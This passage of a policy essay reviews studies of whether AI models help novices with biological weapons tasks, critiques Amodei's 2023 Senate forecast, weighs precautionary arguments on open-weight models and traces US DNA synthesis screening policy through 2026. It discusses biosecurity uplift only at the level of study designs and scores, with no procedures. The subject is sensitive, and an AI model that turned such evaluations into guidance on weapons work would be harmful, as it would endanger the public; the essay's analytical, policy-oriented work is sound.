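Zhang tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices who had access to much the same models as the laboratory participants were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The study's design had weaknesses. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, switching between working with and without models from one task to the next. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, so the first ten supplied a great many of the answers. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. These problems add uncertainty, but they seem unlikely to have produced a fourfold difference.

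The way tests are scored may exaggerate it, though. Three of the eight sets ask people to pick out every correct statement from a list. Reflection, which used later versions of the same tests, gave credit only for a perfect selection. Suppose that a list has six statements and that somebody judges each of them correctly 70% of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

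If a model raises the 70% to 88%, the chance becomes

0.88⁶ ≈ 46%

or nearly four times as high. So under all-or-nothing scoring, a fourfold gain can come from a much less dramatic improvement in judging single statements. (A long laboratory procedure is unforgiving in the same way, which is a good argument for scoring tests like this.)

Novices with models also outscored experts without models on three of the four sets for which Zhang had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

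Reflection ran a trial with newer models before it released Beam. Twenty people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. A specialist scored each plan against 14 criteria and on how far it got through the sequence of steps.

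The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. These averages mean very little, because eight people in the Kimi group and nine in the Beam group scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the two groups would have had similar averages.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". The trial had no group without AI, so its scores can only set an upper limit on uplift, and with ten people that limit is high. One strong plan in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the person who scored 56 matters most, because harm would come from the few who succeed. The trial did address the narrower question of whether Beam would add anything to the open-weight models people already have, and on that question its results are mildly reassuring.

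| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Plan a fictional attack | Internet, with or without one of two models | +0.12 and −0.56 on a nine-point scale | p = 0.87 and p = 0.25 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks on creating a threat | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students, out of 10 | Not significant |
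| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | Make bacteria produce a protein | Internet, with or without o1 | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt | Too small to test |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | Internet, with or without mid-2025 models | 5.2% against 6.6% finished | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of problems on a computer | Internet, with or without mostly 2025 models | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
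| Reflection, 2026 | 20 novices | Plan the reconstruction of a virus | Beam or Kimi K3, no group without AI | Average 0.4 against 6.6, both medians zero | Not significant |

### Why the results differ

Model generation explains part of the pattern, since GPT-4 had little measurable effect in early 2024 and Anthropic found clear effects with its own models a year or two later. But participants in the two largest studies of novices, Zhang's and Active Site's, used models of about the same age, so model generation can't explain the gap between those studies.

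The obvious difference between those two studies is that participants answered questions in one and had to make something in the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

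It is hard to separate tasks that need hands-on skill from tasks that people can learn from text. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually get from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. Most participants failed to assemble DNA, even though that task begins with a problem that a computer could solve. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience to stop attackers, and the cell-culture result gives them some support. But only 5% to 7% of participants finished all three tasks, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, which is evidence that inexperience is still a barrier.

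Users' skill may affect how much they gain from a model, but these trials could barely detect such an effect. The review argues that people with some university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, although neither gain was significant. In the Active Site trial, people with more biology experience didn't benefit noticeably more from the models, but the researchers could check this only for cell culture, and everyone in the trial was nearly a beginner. Experts could also gain less, because they have less left to learn. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of experts in a laboratory, and METR expects such trials to be considerably harder to run.

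People do not always draw out what a model knows. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture, though a picture might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Training alone may not solve this. Everyone had already had four hours of instruction in using the models, and participants who used them more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

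A trial measures a model and its users together. If models become easier to use, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for badly phrased questions, uplift can grow even if the models' knowledge of biology does not. A null result therefore becomes outdated sooner than the models' test scores would suggest.

None of these figures converts directly into a risk to the public. The Active Site team worked with forecasters who tried to link the trial results to that risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The top of the pooled interval for mid-2025 models was a 2.6-fold uplift. The forecasters' figure is a judgement about something nobody has observed, but it illustrates how a very large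 effect in a trial may mean a much smaller increase in danger, which could still matter a lot.

### Amodei's forecast three years on

Amodei told the Senate on 25 July 2023 that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. Two years later, on 25 July 2025, participants in Active Site's eight-week trial were about halfway through. They were using the best models of the time with the filters off, so the trial also met his condition that safeguards be absent.

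At that point the models had not filled in all the steps for novices. They gave wrong advice about materials, and about one in twenty of their users completed the core tasks. The trial was also easier than reality, because it excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. If Amodei meant that ordinary people with a chatbot would be able to carry out the whole process, that had not happened by the early date.

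No comparable test exists for the later date, July 2026. By then, models had improved a great deal on written problems and had stopped making several of the errors that held people back in 2025. But Reflection's novices, using models from 2026, mostly scored zero on a written plan. These are different kinds of evidence about different people, and they don't settle whether a novice with the best closed model of that summer could have finished the laboratory tasks.

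Amodei's forecast is also hard to judge because he gave dates but no probability. If by "substantial risk" he meant a 20% chance, the outcome he feared was unlikely anyway, and its failure to occur is hardly evidence against him. If he meant 80%, the laboratory trial is fairly strong evidence against his forecast, at least for the two-year version.

Amodei's reasoning is easier to judge than his forecast. He used the growth of computing power and better algorithms to predict what models would know, and used that to predict what people could do. The first step has held up well, as models went in less than two years from answering hard questions correctly some of the time to outscoring nearly all specialists on questions from the specialists' own fields. The second has held up less well because a model's knowledge turned out to be a poor guide to people's success in the lab.

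Experts and experienced forecasters later made the same mistake with more information. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, they predicted on average that 27% of participants with models would finish the core tasks, against 12% of those without. They were badly wrong about how many people would finish, but may not have been wrong about the ratio, since their predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's very wide interval.

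Later evidence fits Anthropic's blog post, published the day after the testimony, better than it fits the testimony. The 2024 trials fit the post's judgement that the effects were still small. The company's later trials and Zhang's results fit the post's warning that the effects were growing, at least for written work.

### What hindsight can say about October 2023

Later studies show that the missing evidence on written tasks could have been gathered earlier. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 with a control group, and OpenAI published a trial with 100 people seven months after the MIT paper. Both used methods that were available in the spring of 2023. METR's author thinks the laboratory trial should have happened earlier too, though it took over a year and could not have been ready for an order signed in October 2023. So it is fair to ask why nobody with funding had commissioned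 a controlled comparison sooner.

It is less clear that having the results would have changed much. Take the earlier example of someone who gives a 20% chance to a chatbot helping novices a lot, and suppose that RAND's and OpenAI's studies each had a 30% chance of detecting the effect if it was real. Two independent null results would bring the 20% down to about 12%:

(0.20 × 0.70²) / (0.20 × 0.70² + 0.80 × 0.95²) = 0.098 / 0.82 ≈ 12%

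An official who thought a study of the problem was worth commissioning at 20% would almost certainly still have thought so at 12%. But the drop could have changed the decision on a burdensome restriction that only just seemed worthwhile at 20%. Both results concerned the models of 2023, while officials were also worried about later ones.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 are evidence about that second worry, but not about how well anyone reasoned about it in 2023. Anyone who would have praised the order after a result of 40% against 19%, but blames it after 5% against 7%, is judging officials by a result that nobody could have given them for another two years.

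## The argument from precaution

Officials in October 2023 could not have waited for the laboratory trial of 2025, and some of the people advising them thought they should not wait for any trial. Their case for acting early does not depend on anyone having measured uplift. Put together from what several people have said and written, it runs:

1. A biological attack could do vast and irreversible harm, and AI may enable more people to carry one out.
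2. AI models improve faster than researchers can finish studies or legislators can pass laws.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
4. Some precautions are cheap, and are useful even if the worry about chatbots is mistaken.
5. So officials should act before anyone has proved that chatbots provide uplift.

Amodei held much of this in July 2023, when he warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security, especially from the misuse of AI in biology. A blog post from 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, puts rough numbers on the harm. Covid killed about 30 million people. The author guesses that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, that gives

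0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

The author's own total is about 100,000, which would take a chance of roughly a third of one percent, or some pandemics much worse than Covid. According to the post, the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to attempt such an attack.

Amodei advised senators to "skate to where the puck is going" and set policy for the technology that would exist in two to three years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They add that the early uplift studies quickly became outdated.

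Hardly anyone disputes that published weights are out of a developer's control. The hackathon paper's case was based on this point, and Kapoor and colleagues accepted this point even though they criticised the paper. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites can delete their copies of a model, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find one elsewhere. The developer also can't make people install a corrected version.

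Biosecurity specialists have often argued for cheap precautions. David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed, saying that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring the most benefit for the money. The 2025 blog post makes a similar judgement about screening DNA orders.

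### Weak and strong precaution

Acting before there is proof could mean commissioning a study or banning a product, and people have called both "precaution". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known formulations. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

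For AI the gap between them is enormous. The Rio wording would allow officials to order a study or a screening rule on the evidence of 2023. Under the Wingspread wording, Meta might have had to prove that Llama 2 was safe before releasing it, and it is hard to see how the developer of a more capable model could ever do that. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. (The companies released them with extra safeguards, which OpenAI called a "precautionary approach" in the absence of definitive evidence.)

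In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle and rejects the strong one. Under the weak version, he suggests, weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. Much of Biden's order consisted of studies, reports and consultations, which fit the lower end of that scale.

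### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Officials may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy.

In biology, waiting would not produce all the missing evidence. Researchers who directly tested whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, so they often study harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. An official who insists on a direct demonstration may therefore be asking for evidence that no one can lawfully provide.

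But rapid AI progress can also make early rules miss their target. The order's main reporting threshold was based on the number of operations used to train a model. Developers have since made large gains by having models do more computing when answering, which isn't included in such a threshold. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that such thresholds will remain effective. To aim policy at the technology of two to three years later, policymakers would have needed to know what it would look like, and in 2023 nobody knew in much detail.

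The dilemma of whether to act or wait for more evidence predates AI. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes guidance, in effect until 2023, that invited US agencies to consider delaying a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has downsides too. He points out that an agency would often need the information it is waiting for to work out whether waiting is worthwhile.

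Officials in 2023 could have started cheap measures and commissioned a controlled comparison of written tasks at the same time, so the choice was less stark than it sounds.

### When asking for evidence is a way to delay

A demand for more evidence can also be a tactic. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industry interests promoted biased science and told the public that there was not enough evidence to act. They also print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subjects blacked out, and ask readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on the climate, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about a California AI bill.

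This history is a good reason to ask who gains from waiting, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who still wanted proof in 1965 were resisting existing evidence. The critics of 2023 were asking for a comparison that nobody had published. The danger was also real in all four examples, and we would need to count false alarms too before deciding how suspicious to be of calls for more evidence.

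Commercial motives in AI don't all favor delay. Tobacco companies wanted delay, but Anthropic was among those warning of the danger in 2023. A commenter under the 2025 blog post found it convenient that leading AI companies, and employees with large stakes in them, thought open models so dangerous.

The ozone layer is a better parallel. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and how the prediction led people to check. A warning based on thin evidence is at least a legitimate reason to investigate.

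Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including registering the most advanced models, assessing risks before release and reporting incidents. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of them as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

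Their opponents may agree with more of this than the tone of the debate suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise an article by seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who had also worked with Kapoor on the marginal-risk framework. But in the sentence they quote, the researchers ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", and most reporting rules are not highly committal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, also favours more transparency and reporting by the leading developers.

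A reporting rule doesn't guarantee useful evidence, though. The European Union now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess biological risks. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the results are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A government that wants to know how much uplift a model provides would have to specify the comparison group.

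### What a restriction would cost

Sunstein objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who had to prevent every possible harm would have to stop a company from releasing a model that might help an attacker, and also from withholding one that might help someone develop a vaccine. He argues that people overlook this because they concentrate on the danger in front of them and neglect the benefits they would lose.

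Those benefits are considerable. Amodei told senators that AI could greatly speed up treatments for diseases such as cancer. He admitted that the strict safety tests he wanted might slow AI development substantially, but thought this might be necessary. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models let people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to a minority language or a medical task, let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let more researchers look for flaws.

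The 2025 blog post argues that people mainly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against releasing open models at a certain level of ability, even though its author expects such releases to cause about 100,000 deaths a year. Open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and the author thinks this probably reduces the larger danger by enough to outweigh the deaths. The author doesn't campaign for the releases either, and calls the deaths "a large tax in blood". The estimate of the benefit is very debatable, and one commenter had found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models at all. But since the author already accepts the harm, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue about the benefits.

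The best reply to Sunstein comes from his own later work. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. A developer who holds back a model's weights for a year can still publish them afterwards, but can't take them back once they are published.

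This is a strong argument for a pause before release, but it has two weaknesses. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient before a delayed treatment arrives. The option is also worth much less if someone else publishes a comparable model in the meantime. By late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Chinese companies had become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. An American limit would have had more effect in 2023, when Meta was a leading source of open models. Governments have other tools, but these are also limited. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

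### Huge stakes and unknown odds

If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any measure. Suppose somebody claims that a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance each year of leading to the deaths of all eight billion people. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, enough to justify a very expensive rule. But one could make the same claim about search engines or university virology courses, and nobody could prove the number wrong.

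Sunstein describes two habits of mind that make this worse. One is "probability neglect", in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. The other is judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind. A box of test tubes in the White House was well suited to encouraging both.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has offered an answer, which Sunstein discusses in the 2024 article. Gardiner imagines a choice between an option where you either receive $100 or get shot and one where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it makes sense to take the second, because its worst outcome is much less bad. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome is called *maximin*. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends it only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about the gains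 they might give up, and they can hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternative. He adds that the threat has to be realistic, to rule out invented catastrophes.

The exercises of 2023 helped show that the threat was realistic. Gryphon had no control group, but it found that newer models answered better than older ones, which made it credible that later models would help attackers more. By 2026, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, government testing institutes and developers, in their own reports, were treating a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

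A government that funds a study meets Rawls's condition of giving up little, but one that restricts open-weight models does not, because it gives up benefits that many people care about a great deal. Sunstein lists the loss of large benefits, or possible "miracles", among the situations in which maximin runs into serious trouble.

Regulators can sometimes do without probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting wherever in that range the benefits fall. Screening might pass this test if someone could put a believable lower limit on its benefits. The harms and benefits of open-weight models could both be anywhere from very small to enormous, and Sunstein accepts that the method can't settle such a case.

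### Temporary rules that stay

Another worry is that officials will call a rule provisional and then keep it or extend it. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation creeps in this way, but reply that a duty to report information leads to stricter rules only if the information persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer if the information is sound, but policymakers can also be persuaded by evidence that looks stronger than it is, as the repeated citation of the MIT exercise shows.

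The reply is much weaker for limits on open-weight models. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than one they reach through a company's website, so a rule that kept weights private would cut off some of the evidence that could justify lifting the rule. A study doesn't have this problem, because it ends once it is delivered.

Political pressure can also work against precautions. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when it costs money now and its benefits are far off. Biden's order did not become permanent, since President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A law would have been harder to undo. Congress could meet much of this objection by giving a restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters would need better evidence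 to renew it.

### Why so few people have tried

US universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis noted that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. A commenter under the 2025 blog post made the point more broadly, recalling that the security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply. People submitted plenty of ideas, the commenter said, but terrorists have mostly not tried such attacks.

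This is probably the best evidence that a lack of knowledge isn't the only thing preventing attacks. Amodei replies, in a 2026 essay that Transformer quotes, that AI could give malicious but otherwise average people the ability to carry them out. People who spend years earning a doctorate have careers to lose and have worked closely with supervisors and colleagues, so their good behaviour may be a poor guide to what others would do with the same ability.

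Even if it were a good guide, it could not rule out a serious danger. At 10,000 doctorates a year, 25 years would produce 250,000 people. Suppose that none of them has deliberately tried to start a pandemic. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*:

3 / 250,000 ≈ 1 in 83,000

If AI gave the same ability to ten million more people, a rate that high would mean about 120 attackers. The true rate could be far lower, and many of those doctorates have nothing to do with pathogens. The calculation also assumes that AI gives people the ability. In the laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 did not do this for most of the novices. Still, a good record among a few hundred thousand people is only weak evidence that ten million would be safe.

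Skilled people may also pose a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support" weapons development. That wording does not establish what the scientists intended. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, the most publicised exercises of 2023 tested the wrong people, and the case for precaution depends more on how much a chatbot helps someone already trained than on whether it can teach a beginner.

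### What the argument supports

| Premise | Studies | Synthesis screening | Limits on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The harm could be vast and irreversible** | Holds | Holds | Holds, but some lost benefits are irreversible too |
| **Models outpace studies and laws** | Holds as a reason to start early, though results date quickly | Matters little, since suppliers check orders whichever model the customer used | Holds, but a rule may also miss its target |
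| **Nobody can recall published weights** | Not needed | Not needed | Holds, and is the main reason to act before a release |
| **The measure is cheap, and useful even if the worry is mistaken** | Holds | Largely holds, with some burden on suppliers and customers | Fails |

The precautionary argument for studies and screening does not require proof of uplift, so someone who thought the MIT exercise worthless could have supported both in October 2023.

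The argument fails for limits on open-weight models because it assumes that the precaution has only small drawbacks. If the worry is mistaken, a limit has large drawbacks and does little good. Its supporters therefore need evidence that a particular kind of model would add a great deal to what attackers can already do, which the hackathon did not provide. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, which is a good reason to collect that evidence beforehand. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to do this, such as letting auditors examine a model first or releasing it to progressively larger groups. They also advise testing what happens when people retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

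Bengio and colleagues point out that judging each release separately carries its own risk, because many small increases in danger can add up. If every release added 5% to the existing danger, fifteen releases would roughly double it, though each might have looked acceptable at the time. That is a serious argument for agreeing on an overall limit in advance. But choosing that limit requires some measure of the total danger, and in 2023 nobody had a measure even for a single model. Precaution alone could justify little more than the order's consultation on open-weight models.

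## The argument from a political opportunity, and whether the measures lasted

Someone who fully accepted the precautionary case could still have asked officials to wait a few months for the first controlled trials. The usual reply is that governments rarely take up subjects like DNA screening, and when they do, the political opportunity to act is brief.

### Why advocates hurry

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such moments in 1984. He described three processes that run more or less separately in any government. Problems compete for attention. Specialists work on proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Elections, appointments and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when the three come together, and advocates can then attach a proposal they already have to a newly noticed problem. The window closes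 when attention moves elsewhere, officials change, or everyone feels they have dealt with the matter.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, apply this account to synthesis screening. It fits 2023 well, because ChatGPT had attracted the attention and the White House was already drafting an order on AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces the screening proposal to 2004, when the Harvard biologist George Church circulated a plan for screening every order. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended tying research funding to suppliers that screen, and a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute made the case again in 2015. Officials set out to revise the voluntary guidance in 2018, let the work lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order.

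The case for hurrying was that seventeen years of recommendations had produced only voluntary guidance, and a president was about to sign a long executive order on AI that had room for a few paragraphs on DNA. An official who waited for a controlled trial might have gotten better evidence but missed the chance to put the provision in the order.

In Kingdon's account, advocates often start with a solution and wait for a problem to come along. If that happened with screening, the chatbot exercises could have been politically useful without establishing uplift.

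A political opportunity can also let bad proposals pass. In December 2004 Congress passed a large intelligence reform act with a short section that made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission. The section defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered a vaccine, and DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them party to a serious felony. The advisory board recommended repeal two years later.

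A closing political opportunity is therefore a reason to adopt a measure now instead of later, but only if the measure is worth adopting. In 2023, studies and screening were worth adopting, but limits on open-weight models were not, because the evidence for them was missing.

### Would three months have mattered?

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal government actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from September 2022 to January 2026. Three of the 18 came in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was available. One was a letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address biosecurity risks caused by AI. Two screening bills followed in July 2023, one of them sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican. Six of the 18 came before Biden's order and eleven after it.

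The count is crude, because it gives a letter the same weight as an executive order. It also leaves out the steps officials took in 2020 and 2022 to revise the guidance, so the rise was probably less abrupt than it looks. But the political opportunity was already emerging before anyone had run the exercises of 2023, and it did not end abruptly afterwards.

RAND and OpenAI published their controlled results at the end of January 2024, when Biden had almost a year left in office. Officials could have known that RAND's were coming, since RAND had described the study two weeks before the signing. Suppose that the White House had held back the screening provision until 31 January. The order allowed 180 days for a framework and another 180 for agencies to make it a condition of funding:

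31 January 2024 + 360 days = 25 January 2025

That is a few days after Donald Trump took office. The actual deadline was 24 October 2024, so the three months mattered a good deal for the formal deadline. They did not affect when researchers had to comply, because officials eventually set the starting date at 26 April 2025, when Trump was already president.

The argument is much stronger against anyone who wanted to wait for a laboratory trial. Active Site did not publish its trial results until 2026, so an official who insisted on such evidence could not have acted during Biden's term.

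Two null results might also have ended interest in the subject, and the screening provision might then have been dropped from the order. If so, screening was in the order because of a belief that the available evidence did not support.

### What became of the measures

The studies were the hardest measures to undo. In July 2024, the Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models, which recommended that the government monitor their risks but not restrict them for the time being. The National Academies published their study of AI and biology in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order that commissioned it. Developers' duty to report on powerful models ended when he revoked the order.

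OSTP, the White House science office, published its screening framework in April 2024 and revised it in September. Suppliers to federally funded researchers could simply attest that they followed it. The standards agency NIST was supposed to write the technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security was supposed to devise stress tests. Neither had finished when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

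The framework remained in place after the revocation, but its legal basis was uncertain. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework was due to start, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it. RAND's history of the policy describes the order as rescinding the framework. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies "will revise or replace" it. Researchers were confused. Some thought the voluntary guidance of 2023 was back in effect, while others thought the framework had permanently replaced it.

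OSTP missed the deadline in August 2025. Officials also missed a November deadline for a strategy covering research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The administration had kept the screening of orders and customers among its priorities in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the delays did not mean it had given up on the idea. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled important biosecurity work at the health department. That may explain part of the delay, although the August deadline was OSTP's.

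The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a considerably stricter system. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, who have to check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST is to verify the screening software and test the suppliers, rather than rely on the suppliers' own assurances. Makers of benchtop DNA printers must build them to refuse unauthorised jobs. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

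Esvelt, the MIT paper's senior author, welcomed the policy as at least a start, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. His doubt is reasonable, since the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

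| Date | Event | Position of federally funded researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | Biden signs the AI order | No duty yet |
| **April 2024** | OSTP publishes its framework | Duty planned for 26 April 2025 |
| **January 2025** | Trump revokes the AI order | Framework remains, on uncertain ground |
| **May 2025** | Trump orders a replacement within 90 days | Confusion about which rules apply |
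| **November 2026** | White House issues the new policy | Duties begin in phases over 340 days |
| **October 2027** | The new policy reaches full force | Full duty, with penalties |

Under the original plan, the last parts of the framework would have taken effect on 13 October 2026. The change therefore delayed the full requirement by about a year and the earliest duties by at least eighteen months. It also added verification and penalties, which the 2024 version had lacked. Whether these were worth the delay depends on how much the self-attested version would have achieved, which is unknown because it was never tried.

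### Did thin evidence make them easy to undo?

Critics can say that the government acted on weak evidence, but the end of its measures within fifteen months doesn't show that the evidence was the cause. Biden had used an executive order, which the next president can revoke with a signature, however good the science behind it. Trump revoked the whole AI order, including its biosecurity provisions.

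The replacement requires more of suppliers, which suggests that doubts about chatbots did not drive the reversal. Trump also had officials rebuild screening under an order about biological research, so his administration could rely on the older argument for screening without endorsing anything witnesses had told Congress in 2023.

That suggests measures may last longer when they don't depend on disputed evidence, but it is a single case with other possible explanations. Many DNA suppliers wanted a common rule, since those that screen have to compete with firms that don't. A measure with such unusual industry support might have come back regardless of the evidence.

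The opposite reading is that Biden's order put screening on the agenda and both parties kept it there. There is plenty of evidence for the second part. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents the Trump order as a continuation of the Biden framework and says the Trump administration "accelerated this momentum". That description is generous, because the policy arrived fifteen months late. In December 2025 a Republican chairman, John Joyce, led a hearing on whether safeguards were keeping up with AI in biology (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk research that also covers the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

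It is harder to credit Biden's order with putting screening on the federal agenda. Trump's first administration had already included it in the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, and twice began revising the screening guidance. The order did something narrower by requiring agencies to impose the funding condition that advisers had recommended since 2006. Trump's policy and the main Senate bill on screening both keep that condition. Biden's officials seem to have left their successors a workable design, but also a framework that still needed revising or replacing.

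Some of the work also survived outside the US government. In September 2024 the main association of DNA suppliers rewrote its screening protocol to match the framework more closely. NIST helped to develop an international standard that includes screening, and Britain published similar guidance, also voluntary, that October. None of these measures needed an American president's continued support. They may have done more for screening in 2025 than the federal requirement did, although nobody has measured how many more orders suppliers checked as a result.

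The order probably helped screening, but only modestly and late. The researchers it was meant to bind will not have to meet its full requirements until four years after Biden signed it.

### What a law would have needed

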